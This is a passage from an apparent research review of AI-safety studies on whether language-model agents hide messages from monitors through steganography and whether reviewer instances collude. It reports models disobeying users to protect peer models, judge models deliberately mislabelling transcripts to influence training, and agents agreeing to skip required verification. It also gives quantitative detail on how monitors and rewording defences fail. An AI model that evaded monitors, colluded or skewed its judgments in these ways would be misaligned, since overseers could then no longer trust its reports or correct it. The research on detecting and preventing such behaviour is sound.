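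The condition also assumes that hiding causes no loss and always works. With imperfect hiding, collusion is worthwhile on average if the gain, minus any loss from hiding, exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. At an ε of 0.02 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, an overseer judging each message on its own catches at most 11% of hidden messages. The penalty would then have to be more than nine times the gain to deter an agent that weighs the two. A trained agent does not necessarily reason this way, and the calculation predicts its behaviour only if training has made it good at finding and following the highest-scoring strategy.

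### What a proof of possibility leaves open

The proof shows only that some program with the right key and access could send undetectable messages. For a developer's own agents to do so, a model would have to carry out the procedure itself or find a tool that does, have a partner with the same key, and have some reason to send a message. Motwani and colleagues judged that the models of the time could not manage the advanced methods.

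Current agents don't meet the assumptions, but that doesn't show they are safe either. The bound describes an ideal detector that knows both distributions exactly, and no real overseer does, so a crude method with a large ε may still get past a monitor that doesn't know what to look for. Only an experiment can establish whether it does for a particular sender, receiver and monitor.

### Measuring a message by its use

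Cachin's definition is also hard to apply to a model's chain of thought, because computing ε requires a sample of ordinary reasoning, and collecting one requires knowing which reasoning contains nothing hidden. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, call this circular and propose instead measuring what different readers can do with the text.

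Their test compares a Receiver, which may have the hidden code, with a Sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that does not. Each attempts a task with and without the text, and the steganographic gap is the Receiver's improvement minus the Sentinel's. If the text raises the Receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90% and the Sentinel's from 50% to 60%, the gap is 30 percentage points. Dividing by the Receiver's improvement of 40 points gives a normalised gap of 0.75, so the Sentinel cannot use three-quarters of the useful information. Cachin's bound does not limit this test because the overseer also observes how the readers act, so in principle the test can expose even a perfectly secure message.

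Anwar and colleagues trained a model to reason about coin flips in a private vocabulary. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the Sentinel did not know the vocabulary and 0.29 when it knew part of it. In another experiment, a model learned to convey loan applicants' nationality indirectly in its summaries. The Receiver had no advantage over the Sentinel in this case, because any capable reader could pick up the same cues. The measure can therefore be used to distinguish hidden messages from those that are only indirect.

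The result depends on the task the overseer chooses. With one set of partly enciphered reasoning, the gap was near zero when the readers had to predict the answer to the original problem, but large when they had to say whether the reasoning mentioned being under evaluation. The experimenter can also measure only what the Receiver does during the test, so an instruction to act next month would go undetected. So would a message that the Receiver ignores because it recognises the test.

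Anwar and colleagues created the hidden codes themselves because current models have only what they call "nascent" abilities in steganography. A single model played both Sender and Receiver. They regard the extension to separate agents as trivial, but choosing a Sentinel is hard when the agents are instances of the same model. If the code is in the weights, another copy can read it as well as the Receiver can, and the gap disappears. A different model may lack the code but also differ in general ability. When Anwar and colleagues used a weaker model as the Sentinel, it sometimes gained more from readable text than the Receiver did, which made the gap negative.

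## Tests of whether language models can hide messages

Since 2024, several research groups have tested whether language models can get hidden messages past a monitor. Most of the tests ask a model to hide a message and count how often it succeeds, so they measure whether the model can do it when asked. Only a few look for hidden messages that nobody requested.

### Three scores

In the usual design, an experimenter gives one model, the sender, a secret and an ordinary task such as writing travel advice. The sender's reply must do the task and also carry the secret. A receiver tries to recover the secret from the reply, and a monitor judges whether the reply hides anything. Experimenters often use the same model for two of these roles.

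The main results are three numbers: the share of secrets that the receiver recovers, the share of replies that the monitor flags, and the size of the secret in bits. A secret of n bits is one of 2ⁿ possibilities, so a receiver that guesses at random gets a 4-bit secret right one time in 16 and a 24-bit secret right one time in about 16.8 million. The size also limits what agents could do with the channel. With four bits, an agent could tell a partner which of 16 prearranged plans to follow, but could not send a new plan or even a short password.

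An experimenter also has to score recovery and detection on the same replies. Suppose the receiver recovers 60% of the secrets and the monitor flags 40% of the replies. If the monitor flags exactly the replies the receiver failed to read, 60% of the secrets get through unnoticed. If it flags only replies the receiver read correctly, 20% get through unnoticed.

### Results from 2024 and 2025

Motwani and colleagues tested models that are now more than two years old, and OpenAI's GPT-4 clearly outperformed the others. *NEST* (Karpov, 2026), a later study that reviews this work, reports that GPT-4 conveyed at most 26% of its secrets when prompted to hide them. Motwani and colleagues also found that more capable models were better at hiding messages, and that this ability outpaced monitors of equal capability.

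*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, summarises tests that also looked for unrequested collusion. They found that hidden collusion could arise without an explicit incentive, and even when the agents' instructions forbade it. Neither the survey nor the original work takes this as proof that the models meant to deceive anyone. A system optimised for a joint task may drift towards secret communication if that makes the task easier.

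Yohan Mathew and colleagues studied that kind of pressure in *Hidden in Plain Text*, which first appeared in 2024. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mathew's team produced collusion either by training the models' weights or by having separate models read scored examples and rewrite the agents' instructions. This comes closer to spontaneous use of hidden messages than a direct request does, although the experimenters still designed the score that rewarded collusion.

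Karpov adds that when o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, colluded in that study, it tended to drop hints rather than hide messages. Such a hint is like a job reference that praises only the candidate's punctuality. Anyone can read it, and an experienced employer knows what it means. When directly asked to, models in the study did hide messages of up to about 4.6 bits, which is enough to pick out one of 24 possibilities.

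*The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* (Karpov, Adeleke and colleagues, 2025) tested models through direct requests, training, and scenarios in which a model might have an incentive to hide its reasoning without being told to. The paper describes the models' abilities as rudimentary, but explicit instructions on how to hide information improved them markedly. According to *NEST*, the largest message was 32 bits, enough to specify one of more than 4 billion possibilities, but the sender and receiver had to coordinate beforehand. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to test whether Llama-8B, a small model from Meta, would develop its own code, and it did not.

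*Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, 2026) tested models that answer without a long reasoning phase and found that they also needed help to hide messages. Under standard conditions, these models could not hide even short messages without the monitor noticing. They could succeed when the experimenters gave them a scratchpad that the monitor did not read and let them agree on a code.

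A scratchpad lets the sender draft a reply, check it and try again. Today's reasoning models can do this in the chain of thought they write before answering, and agents on a shared job often have files or forums in which they could agree on a code. A test under "standard conditions" may therefore give a model less help than it would have in use. But developers can read the chain of thought, files and forums, so whether a message stays hidden depends on whether anyone reads them.

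### Hidden messages and hidden reasoning

Many of these studies test two different abilities and call both steganography. One is an agent's ability to pass a secret to another instance, and the other is its ability to hide its own reasoning from someone who reads its chain of thought.

An agent passing a secret message needs a partner who can decode it, but it knows what it wants to say before it starts writing. An agent hiding its reasoning needs no partner, because the same instance writes the text and uses it, but it must work out each step while disguising it in text about something else. Evidence about hidden messages is more relevant to collusion between instances, though an agent that could hide its reasoning could also plan the collusion unseen.

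Karpov tested the two separately. For hidden reasoning, he tested three models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) and two from OpenAI (GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini). He chose arithmetic problems, equations and mazes that each model could usually solve with open reasoning but not without it. The model then had to answer an unrelated question and hide its working for the problem in that answer.

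A trial counted as a success only if the hidden solution was correct and the monitor noticed nothing. The model also had to fail the same problem both when it answered immediately and when it first wrote 400 full stops. A model performs more computation as it writes more text, whatever the text contains. Without the full-stop condition, an experimenter might credit hidden reasoning with an improvement that came from the extra computation alone.

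No model succeeded in more than 11% of trials on any type of problem, and most combinations of model and problem produced no successes. Karpov also compared the trials in which either hidden reasoning or the full stops worked, but not both. For Claude Opus 4.6, the full stops worked in all 128 of these trials. For GPT-5.4-mini, the full stops worked in 14 and hidden reasoning in 11, a difference that could easily be chance. Karpov concludes that the full stops did better throughout, but the GPT-5.4-mini results support only the weaker claim that hidden reasoning gave no measurable advantage.

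In his other experiment, he removed the reasoning and gave 34 models a sequence of numbers and a method for hiding it in the answer to an everyday question. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, getting every digit right in 54% of trials with four digits, but it never did so with 16. When the sequence consisted of single-digit numbers, the monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, caught only about 1% of Opus 4.5's texts.

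Claude Opus 4.5 also scored 100% on sequences of eight single-digit numbers. The numbers in each sequence move in equal steps, so if they rise, as in Karpov's examples, only three sequences are possible: 0 to 7, 1 to 8 and 2 to 9. A receiver given this pattern would get less than 2 bits of information from the text, compared with about 27 bits if all 100 million combinations of eight digits were possible. The small number of options may also explain why the model did worse, at 77%, with four single-digit numbers, for which 12 rising sequences are possible. The model still had to work all eight digits into natural prose, so the result is good evidence that it can hide a given sequence, but weaker evidence that it could send a partner something unexpected.

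Refusals also make the scores harder to interpret, because a low score on the counting task may reflect refusal rather than inability. The newer GPT-5 models scored below GPT-4.1 on this task and refused more often. One of them, GPT-5.2, refused the instruction but still hid part of the sequence in 6 of 644 trials. Claude Opus 4.7 refused the preliminary test and returned empty replies, so Karpov left it out of the reasoning experiment.

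Researchers have also tested whether models hide their reasoning without being asked to. If a model relies on a code in its chain of thought, rewording that text should make its answers worse. Karpov cites a 2023 study in which Lanham and colleagues reworded a large model's reasoning, and a 2025 experiment in which Fabien Roger trained Claude 3.7 to reason in reworded text. Neither found signs of a code. Karpov calls both results weak evidence, and developers have since replaced the models tested.

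### Codes that develop through use

Most of the tests so far gave the sender and receiver a code or a chance to agree on one. Dineen and colleagues tested whether two agents could develop a code simply by working together. They used models from mid-2026, including three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna).

In the main test, the sender knows which of four network connections is malicious. It has instructions to keep this confidential and to summarise a public report that contains no clue to the answer. A monitor compares each summary with the report and blocks anything that looks like disclosure. The receiver reads the summary and chooses a connection to block. Both agents then learn whether the choice was right, and they score as a team if it was. Nobody gives them a code, and their weights stay fixed through all 60 rounds.

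Each sender played ten games, always with Sol as receiver and monitor. The scores below come from checks after the last round, in which a receiver that guessed would be right 25% of the time:

| Sender | Summaries delivered | Correct choices by the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.4% | 21.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 36.9% |
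| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 3.8% |

Luna scored low because its summaries, though they nearly always reached the receiver, contained nothing useful. Sonnet scored well below chance because its summaries were usually blocked, which counts as a failure. Opus succeeded in three of its ten games. In one of those, the receiver could identify 13 of 16 answers without having seen any earlier rounds, so the sender had apparently used a recognisable code.

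Sol's summaries, by contrast, depended on the receiver's memory of earlier rounds. When Dineen and colleagues removed that memory, the receiver's score on the same summaries fell to 26.2%. When they kept the memory but substituted a summary written for another connection, the receiver chose that other connection in all 160 cases. It had learned to interpret slight differences in wording that meant nothing without the memory of earlier rounds. The monitor lacked that history too, because it saw only the report and one summary at a time.

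The secret is one of four equally likely answers, so it contains 2 bits. If the receiver's errors fall evenly on the wrong answers, an accuracy of 98.8% corresponds to about 1.9 bits per summary. When Dineen and colleagues had another agent reword the final summaries, accuracy fell to 45%, which is still better than chance but corresponds to only about 0.14 bits. Rewording therefore removed more than nine-tenths of the information. But when they had every summary reworded from the first round onward, three new pairs of agents still learned to communicate, finishing with accuracies of 75%, 87.5% and 87.5%, or between 0.8 and 1.3 bits per summary. A defence that works against an established code may be much less effective against agents that learn while it is in place.

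Rewording also harms honest work. Dineen and colleagues judged that only 28 of the 160 cases combined an accurate original with a faithful rewrite. Even in those 28, the receiver's correct answers fell from 28 to 12, so altered facts cannot explain the whole drop.

This experiment falls somewhere between testing ability on request and testing spontaneous use, because the instructions forbid disclosure but the score rewards it. The results don't establish that the sender meant to leak anything, since a receiver can learn from habits the sender never intended as signals. In a simpler version of the test, the sender chose among four ready-made sentences, and even a sender with no memory of earlier rounds tended to use a particular sentence for a particular secret. Accuracy was higher when the sender could remember what had worked, however, so habit was only part of the explanation.

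In the simpler version, pairs that kept getting feedback on whether they had succeeded finished about 29 percentage points higher than pairs that stopped getting it after eight rounds. Developers usually give agents this kind of feedback when they want them to improve at a shared task.

Agents that can run programs may not need to develop a secret code by trial and error. Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, report that agents with web search and code execution built working hidden channels. A test that withholds tools can therefore greatly understate what an agent could do with them.

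### Failures of the sender and the receiver

A recovery score can also mislead when the experiment gives every model the same help. If the receiver returns the wrong answer, the sender may have failed to hide the secret, or the receiver may have failed to find it. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these two failures apart in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*. They collected 7,200 texts from Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, each written under one of six rules for hiding a secret. A program then checked every text for the secret without relying on the receiver.

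In 168 texts the program found a secret that the receiver had missed. An experimenter who looked only at recovery would have counted all of them as failures, even though the sender had succeeded.

The program was not a complete check either. Tailor and colleagues read some of the texts and found that models had hidden secrets in forms the instructions did not specify, so they extended the program. It then found 706 such texts, 675 of them written by Gemini. To rule out coincidence, the researchers paired 1,500 texts with unrelated secrets, and the added checks found no matches. They still treat the finding as exploratory because they designed the checks after seeing the data. The extended program may also miss secrets hidden in forms that nobody has thought to look for.

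Receivers differed widely in how many secrets they recovered from the same texts. Of 158 secrets hidden in one such form, Gemini recovered 157, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 one. Gemini had written nearly all these texts, which fits the idea that a model reads its own habits best, but other models could read more of them with instructions. When the researchers explained how to extract the secret, this raised Claude Haiku's score on the same 72 sample texts from 5 to 57 and GPT-5.4-mini's from 16 to 30.

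Successful recovery can also mislead. Tailor and colleagues edited 58 texts so that the hidden secret differed by one character. Gemini returned the original secret in 44 cases and the edited one in four. When they replaced the secret completely, Gemini returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. It was evidently reading the text, but it seems to have replaced small oddities with something more plausible.

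The choice of secret affects the size of the message as well as the recovery score. A random three-letter string has 17,576 possible values, so sending it takes about 14 bits. If the receiver knows that the secret is one of 1,000 common words, the sender has to supply only about 10 bits. Experimenters who want to measure how much information the text carries should therefore use random secrets.

### What a failed test can show

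Some uncertainty comes from the number of trials. In his reasoning experiment, Karpov ran 50 trials for each combination of model and problem. A model that succeeds 6% of the time would still fail all 50 in about one experiment out of 20. More trials would reduce this uncertainty, but Karpov notes that he tested the models only with prompts, so his results cannot rule out abilities that further training would bring out.

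A model's failure to hide a message is more informative when the test gives it at least as much help as it would have in use. If agents with a private scratchpad, a shared code and plenty of feedback still cannot pass a hidden message, agents with less help are unlikely to succeed against the same monitor. If agents fail without such help, the result applies only to agents that also lack it. Neither result can be relied on after the developer changes the model or gives it new tools.

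OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the model reports that it is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when tests instructed it to. However, OpenAI had seen no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary text, which it thought suggested that the risk of evasion might be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

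*GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critical commentary, calls OpenAI's claims about Astra's inability to hide messages unjustified. OpenAI actually reports finding no evidence of this ability, which is a weaker claim than inability. But its conclusion about the limits of evasion does go beyond what it observed, because it assumes that difficult reasoning has to appear somewhere in the text.

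Some evidence goes against that assumption. The news site Transformer reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on mathematics problems that would take a human expert about half an hour, the model could solve them without writing out any reasoning. A model that can do this has less need to hide its reasoning in text, because it could work out the answer internally and hide only the result. Claude Opus 4.5 partly managed that easier task in Karpov's experiment.

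OpenAI's statement also concerns what a single instance writes in its chain of thought, so it leaves open whether two instances of Astra could develop a code between them, as the Sol agents did. Agents don't always need a code to coordinate, and in the July 2026 incident they did so in plain text.

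## Tests of whether AI instances approve each other's work improperly

A reviewer can help another agent without sending it a message, simply by approving its work. This matters most in AI control, the research on keeping AI systems safe to use even if they try to subvert their overseers. Many control protocols have one instance do a job and another check it. The checker may be a copy of the worker, since a weaker model might not understand the worker's output. If the two collude, the overseer receives bad work marked as approved and has no reason to check it again.

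In one experiment, researchers asked isolated instances of a model to get harmful code past a review. The instances usually failed to settle on compatible plans but sometimes succeeded. *Studying Coordination and Collusion in Multi-Agent LLM Code Reviews* gave seven leading models an incentive to get faulty code through peer review, and six of them acted on it.

Control tests like these examine the worst case. Developers want to know whether a protocol would hold if models tried to defeat it, so experimenters instruct models to collude, train them to, or reward them for it. Suppose that instances told to collude get bad work approved in 20% of attempts. The rate in ordinary use would be that 20% multiplied by the share of instances that try to collude, which the experimenters set at 100% by telling every instance to do so. The tests therefore do not measure how often models would collude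 unasked, even when experimenters only offer an incentive.

### Reviewers that favour another model unasked

Some experiments drop the instruction and give the reviewer a reason to care about the result. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, showed judge models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction, such as one to help maintain a system for surveilling citizens. The judge had to say whether the model had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always no.

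The researchers then varied one sentence of the prompt. In the standard version, transcripts that the judge labelled non-compliant would help train future models not to behave that way. Five Claude models gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of calls. When compliant transcripts were to serve as the bad examples instead, Claude Mythos Preview's error rate fell from 85.6% to 16.7% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts and the correct answers had not changed, so these judges could evidently apply the right label and withheld it because of how it would be used in training. In their written reasoning, the judges often acknowledged the refusal before giving the wrong answer.

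Carelessness can't explain the change, because a careless judge would make about as many mistakes whichever way the consequence ran.

A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7%, but the model then gave no valid label in about three-quarters of calls, mostly because it declined to judge. Lynch and colleagues consider declining acceptable. They also warn against generalizing from the rates, because they chose transcripts about matters that Claude models often treat as morally important. Models from other companies mislabelled 1% to 14% of the same transcripts, and they might do worse on subjects they treat as more important.

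The judges' leniency seems to have depended more on the behaviour in a transcript than on whether the transcript was attributed to Claude. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of an Anthropic system card, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 barely favour transcripts attributed to Claude.

Other researchers have studied reviewers that protect a particular model. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* told eight models only about their past dealings with another AI agent, the peer, and gave them tasks that affected it. All eight disobeyed the user's instructions in order to protect the peer, at rates of up to 99%, and did so more often when the peer had a cooperative record. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* lists inflated scores as one form of this protection.

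*Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* describes a test for such inflation. A model marks 20 answers from its peer, and a company policy says that any agent averaging below a threshold, such as 80%, will be shut down. The answers are bad enough that honest marking would put the peer below the threshold. A high mark is weak evidence of inflation unless it is compared with the mark the same model gives the same answers when nothing depends on the result. The 99% is a maximum for protective behaviour in general, so it can't be used to estimate how often reviewers inflate scores.

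Neither line of research shows collusion between two agents, because the judge or marker gets nothing in return and the model it helps need not know about the favour. Both lines of research also rely on prompts that state what will happen to someone as a result of the verdict.

### A rule that reviewers could obey only by rejecting

Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang studied approval in both directions in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026). They did not ask the agents to collude, and no model's survival depended on the verdicts. In *PROVE* (2026), Luo, Fu and colleagues later reused the study's game with the same prompts and tasks, and described how it works.

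Two agents play ten episodes and remember all the earlier ones. At the start of each episode, each agent does its own task, such as checking a piece of code, extracting records or searching a database. Its raw log lists every tool call it made. The agents then exchange five rounds of messages, and each decides whether to accept or reject the other's work. Under the rules, an agent may accept only on the basis of its partner's complete, unsummarised log, and must otherwise reject.

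A verdict scores 10 points if it is correct about the partner's work. Both agents receive the points for both verdicts, so each can score up to 20 per episode. The agents are instructed to maximise their total reward "while complying with the current verdict policy". Afterwards, each agent learns whether the verdicts were right and writes a private reflection that stays in its memory.

Each message can hold only 200 characters. Five messages carry about 1,000, while the logs averaged 5,289, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*, a Polish newspaper report on the study. An agent therefore never receives the full log, and the rule requires the agent to reject the work. But the agents are good at their tasks, and the rejected work is usually correct, so an agent that obeys the rule keeps learning that its verdict was wrong.

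The reviewing instance is in much the same position as a railway inspector who must read a train's entire maintenance file before signing it off but has only ten minutes. If he follows the rule, no train leaves. The trains he holds back nearly always turn out to be fine, and he may eventually start signing without reading the whole file.

Luo and colleagues report that in 93.6% of the games Shi's team ran, across ten models, both agents accepted each other's work without the log at least once, though never in the first episode. *Rzeczpospolita* reports that both agents accepted in 66% of all episodes and that mutual approval became the norm in 79% of games.

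The models differed widely. On the ten task sequences that Luo and colleagues later used for their own tests, both agents approved each other in 14% of episodes with Google's Gemma 4 31B and in 85% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks of the ten models, but its agents still approved each other in 82% of episodes.

Rzeczpospolita describes three routes by which the agents got there:

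- In the negotiated route, the agents agreed in the chat that the log wouldn't fit and that both should accept. Gemini 3.7 Flash did this in 90% of attempts.
- In the reactive route, one agent took the risk of accepting and earned the points, and the other then lowered its own standards. This was typical of GPT-5.6 Luna, at 62.5%.
- In the silent route, both agents separately concluded that they should ignore the rule, without a word about it to each other. Claude Opus 4.6 took this route in 68% of cases.

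### What the reward pays for

Luo and colleagues explain the drift with a calculation. If the partner's work is correct with probability p, an agent without the log earns on average 10p points from its own verdict by accepting and 10(1 − p) by rejecting. Accepting earns more whenever p is above one-half. In this game p is about 0.87, so accepting earns about 8.7 points and rejecting about 1.3.

Since both agents receive the points for both verdicts, each can expect the following in total:

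| | The second accepts | The second rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **The first accepts** | 17.4 | 10 |
| **The first rejects** | 10 | 2.6 |

In Christiano's example of the two cookie thieves, each agent gained a point by interfering with the other, so the thefts could continue only under a truce. Here an agent gains 7.4 points by accepting, whatever its partner does, so it needs no promise from the partner. It still has a reason to persuade the partner to accept, because that gives both of them another 7.4 points.

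An obvious repair is to punish reviewers for the harm they do when they let bad work through. Suppose that accepting earns 1 point if the work is correct and costs 1 + λ points if it is faulty, where λ is the extra penalty for harm. Rejecting loses 1 point if the work is correct and earns 1 if it is faulty. The averages are then

accept: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)

reject: (1 − p) − p

Rejecting pays more only when λ is greater than (4p − 2)/(1 − p). The required penalty rises quickly as the partner becomes more reliable:

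| Chance that the partner's work is correct | Smallest penalty that makes rejecting worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 75% | 4 |
| 87% | about 11 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

A developer would need to know p to set this penalty and would have to raise it as agents improve, because it still depends on whether the work was good. Penalizing every acceptance made without the log avoids this problem. If the penalty is 10 points in the original game, accepting without the log earns 10p − 10, which is at most zero, and rejecting earns 10(1 − p), which is at least zero, so rejecting earns at least as much at any value of p.

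The calculation shows which behaviour earns more, but agents don't necessarily choose it. Luo and colleagues looked for a link between the payoffs and the agents' behaviour in the private reflections that Shi's team had released. Of 100 agents running on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, 98 wrote a reflection that loosened the rule before they first accepted without the log. After such a reflection, agents that were still rejecting accepted in the next episode in 63.8% of cases, compared with 11.4% after any other reflection. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2% and 0%.

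### Removing the reward and the partner

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether removing the reward ends the behaviour, as might be expected if the reward causes it. The models were GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Cahyono let pairs of agents play until both had accepted in two episodes, saved their memory, and restarted each pair from that memory under different conditions. Because the restarted pairs had identical pasts, any difference between conditions comes from the change he made or from chance. He used 15 such pairs per model, all checking code.

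| Share of later episodes in which both agents accept | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained loss of 10 points for accepting without the log | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same loss, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

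Pairs that had never earned a reward never approved each other's work, so the reward is evidently needed to start the behaviour. Most pairs continued after the reward had gone. They also continued when the behaviour lost them points, although they had only four episodes in which to notice the unexplained loss.

Cahyono checked whether the agents were just repeating their earlier verdicts. He took pairs that had mostly rejected until then and changed the rule to allow verdicts based on a summary. Nearly all of them accepted at once, so their record of rejecting had not kept them rejecting. The colluding agents seem to have carried forward a belief that a summary is good enough, along with the reasons they once gave for it.

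He also replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh one that had no memory of the earlier episodes. With the reward switched off, the fresh agent always rejected unverified work, while its partner still accepted it in 73% of verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. When the reward continued, the fresh agent often learned to accept it too. Within five episodes, mutual approval developed in 13 of 15 Gemini runs that kept one experienced agent, compared with 4 of 15 runs in which both agents were fresh. For GPT-6-Luna, the figures were 15 of 30 and 2 of 15. With DeepSeek, mutual approval always developed within five episodes, even when both agents were fresh.

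When one agent already accepts, mutual approval returns sooner even if the newcomer learns to accept at the normal pace. A faster return therefore does not necessarily mean that the experienced agent sped up the newcomer's learning. GPT-6-Luna newcomers accepted in 40% of verdicts beside an experienced agent and 31% beside another fresh one, but the difference was not consistent across pairs. The experienced partner clearly sped up the newcomer only in Gemini, where the newcomer's acceptance rate rose from 22% to 49%.

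The most effective change was to make the rule possible to follow. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs could now get through, and he planted faults in one agent's work. The reviewers had been in the habit of waiving the check, but now they read the logs and accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini.

Cahyono points out that these rates probably overstate the behaviour's persistence, because he continued only the pairs that had formed the habit within ten episodes. Persistence may also depend on the task. In a small pilot where five GPT-6-Luna pairs searched databases instead of checking code, both agents accepted in only 1 of 25 episodes once they knew that the reward had stopped.

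### Training reviewers to wait for the evidence

Luo and colleagues left the game unchanged and retrained the agents. Their method, PROVE, scores a verdict by the evidence behind it. A reviewer that has the full log earns 1 point for a correct verdict and loses 1 for a wrong one. Without the log, it loses 1 point for accepting and gets 0 for rejecting. So when the log is missing, rejecting scores higher than accepting, however reliable the partner is. A correct verdict based on the log scores higher still. The agents never see these scores, which are used only to adjust their weights during training. The game's feedback still marks a proper rejection as wrong whenever the partner's work was correct.

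The method also gives each step its own score. For example, a private reflection gets the score of the agent's next verdict, because that is the verdict it influences. The method also scores the agent's work on its own task. Without this task score, the same training made the model worse at its tasks. After four rounds of updates, it solved 80.8% of them, compared with 86.7% when the task score was included.

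Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 games of six episodes each and tested it on ten full-length games with unfamiliar task sequences. The share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0%. The agents solved 86.5% of their own tasks, compared with 87.0% before. The result held when the researchers reworded the rule and when they halved or doubled the message limit.

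The trained agents faced the same contradiction as before. The feedback marked 86% of their rejections as wrong, compared with 91% for the untrained model. After such feedback, the untrained model wrote a reflection loosening the rule in 78% of cases, compared with 32% for the trained model. The untrained model acted on such a reflection in 72% of cases, compared with 9% for the trained model.

A model that had learned to reject everything would also do well in this test, so the version of the game in which the log can get through is a better test. When it did, the trained agents accepted 92.3% of the time and the untrained ones 92.0%, so training had not made the agents reject indiscriminately.

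The trained agents were not much better at finding faults, though. Luo and colleagues report that the share of faulty work the agents rejected rose from 25.0% to 70.4% across both versions of the game, but most of that rise comes from the version in which rejecting is the only permitted verdict. In the other version, where the log could reach the reviewer, the published rates imply that the trained agents accepted 15 of 28 pieces of faulty work and the untrained agents accepted 18 of 26. The reviewer had the complete log in about 7 of those 15 cases and about 11 of those 18. The training taught the agents to wait for the evidence, but waiting does not help a reviewer that reads the evidence and misses the fault.

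Luo and colleagues worked with only one game. The method needs a check outside the agents' control to confirm that the evidence arrived. It also covers only rules that a program can verify, such as "accept the code only after the tests pass", which excludes rules like "accept the report only if the argument is sound".

### Collusion, or two agents learning the same lesson

All three groups call the behaviour in this game collusion, and they count an episode as collusive whenever both agents accept without the log. Agents can meet this criterion without cooperating, since each might have found out for itself that the rule was reducing its score.

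Agreement between paired agents is weak evidence for or against collusion. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, an untrained agent accepted without the log in 72.5% of its verdicts. If the two decisions in a pair were unrelated, both agents would accept in about 53% of episodes, but both did so in 65%. However, all the agents start by rejecting and end by accepting because they receive the same kind of feedback, and this alone would make their verdicts coincide more often than chance. Shared blind spots don't explain the agreement, because the agents know that the log is missing.

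The main evidence for separate learning is how agents behave when their partner doesn't reciprocate. Luo and colleagues paired an untrained Qwen agent with a trained one that almost always rejected its work. The untrained agent still accepted in 69.0% of its verdicts, close to the 72.5% it reached when paired with another untrained agent. An agent trading favours would presumably have stopped when it got none back. Cahyono told some GPT-6-Luna agents that a stranger had replaced their partner, and they went on accepting almost exactly as often as agents that weren't told.

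He also tested whether these agents would help each other in other ways, as people who have conspired usually do. An auditor asked each agent whether its partner had sent the full log, and said the partner would lose 10 points if it had not. Agents that had accepted their partner's work in 50 of 60 verdicts told the auditor the truth all 60 times. In another test, the partner admitted that its answer might be wrong and asked the agent to accept it as a favour. The agents accepted the wrong answer in only 2 of 27 cases.

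The case for collusion is weakest for GPT-6-Luna, however, because its agents never made an open agreement, while agents running on other models did. One Gemini agent in Cahyono's experiment wrote to its partner, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". According to *Rzeczpospolita*, Gemini 3.7 Flash negotiated in nine out of ten attempts. These agents discussed a rule they both knew, agreed to break it, and gained from doing so. The shared reward gives them a motive to make a deal, since each gets more reward if it can persuade the other.

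Some agents also responded to what their partners did. GPT-6-Luna and Gemini agents accepted less often when paired with a newcomer that rejected their work than with their old partner, and Gemini's acceptance rate fell from 100% to 56%. They may have been withdrawing a favour, but a newcomer that keeps quoting the rule could equally have reminded them of it. In the one episode in which both trained Qwen agents accepted, one had planned to "simply accept her task if she accepts mine", which is a trade, though the model rarely behaved this way.

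*Rzeczpospolita* reports a result that fits neither reading neatly. When Shi's team rewarded Gemini 3.7 Flash agents simply for accepting, mutual approval fell from 72% to zero. Agents that were only trying to earn points should have accepted more. The newspaper's explanation is that the agents broke the rule only when they could justify it by the larger aim of judging the work correctly. This agrees with Cahyono's view that the agents come to believe a summary is enough evidence, and it makes their behavior look less like collusion.

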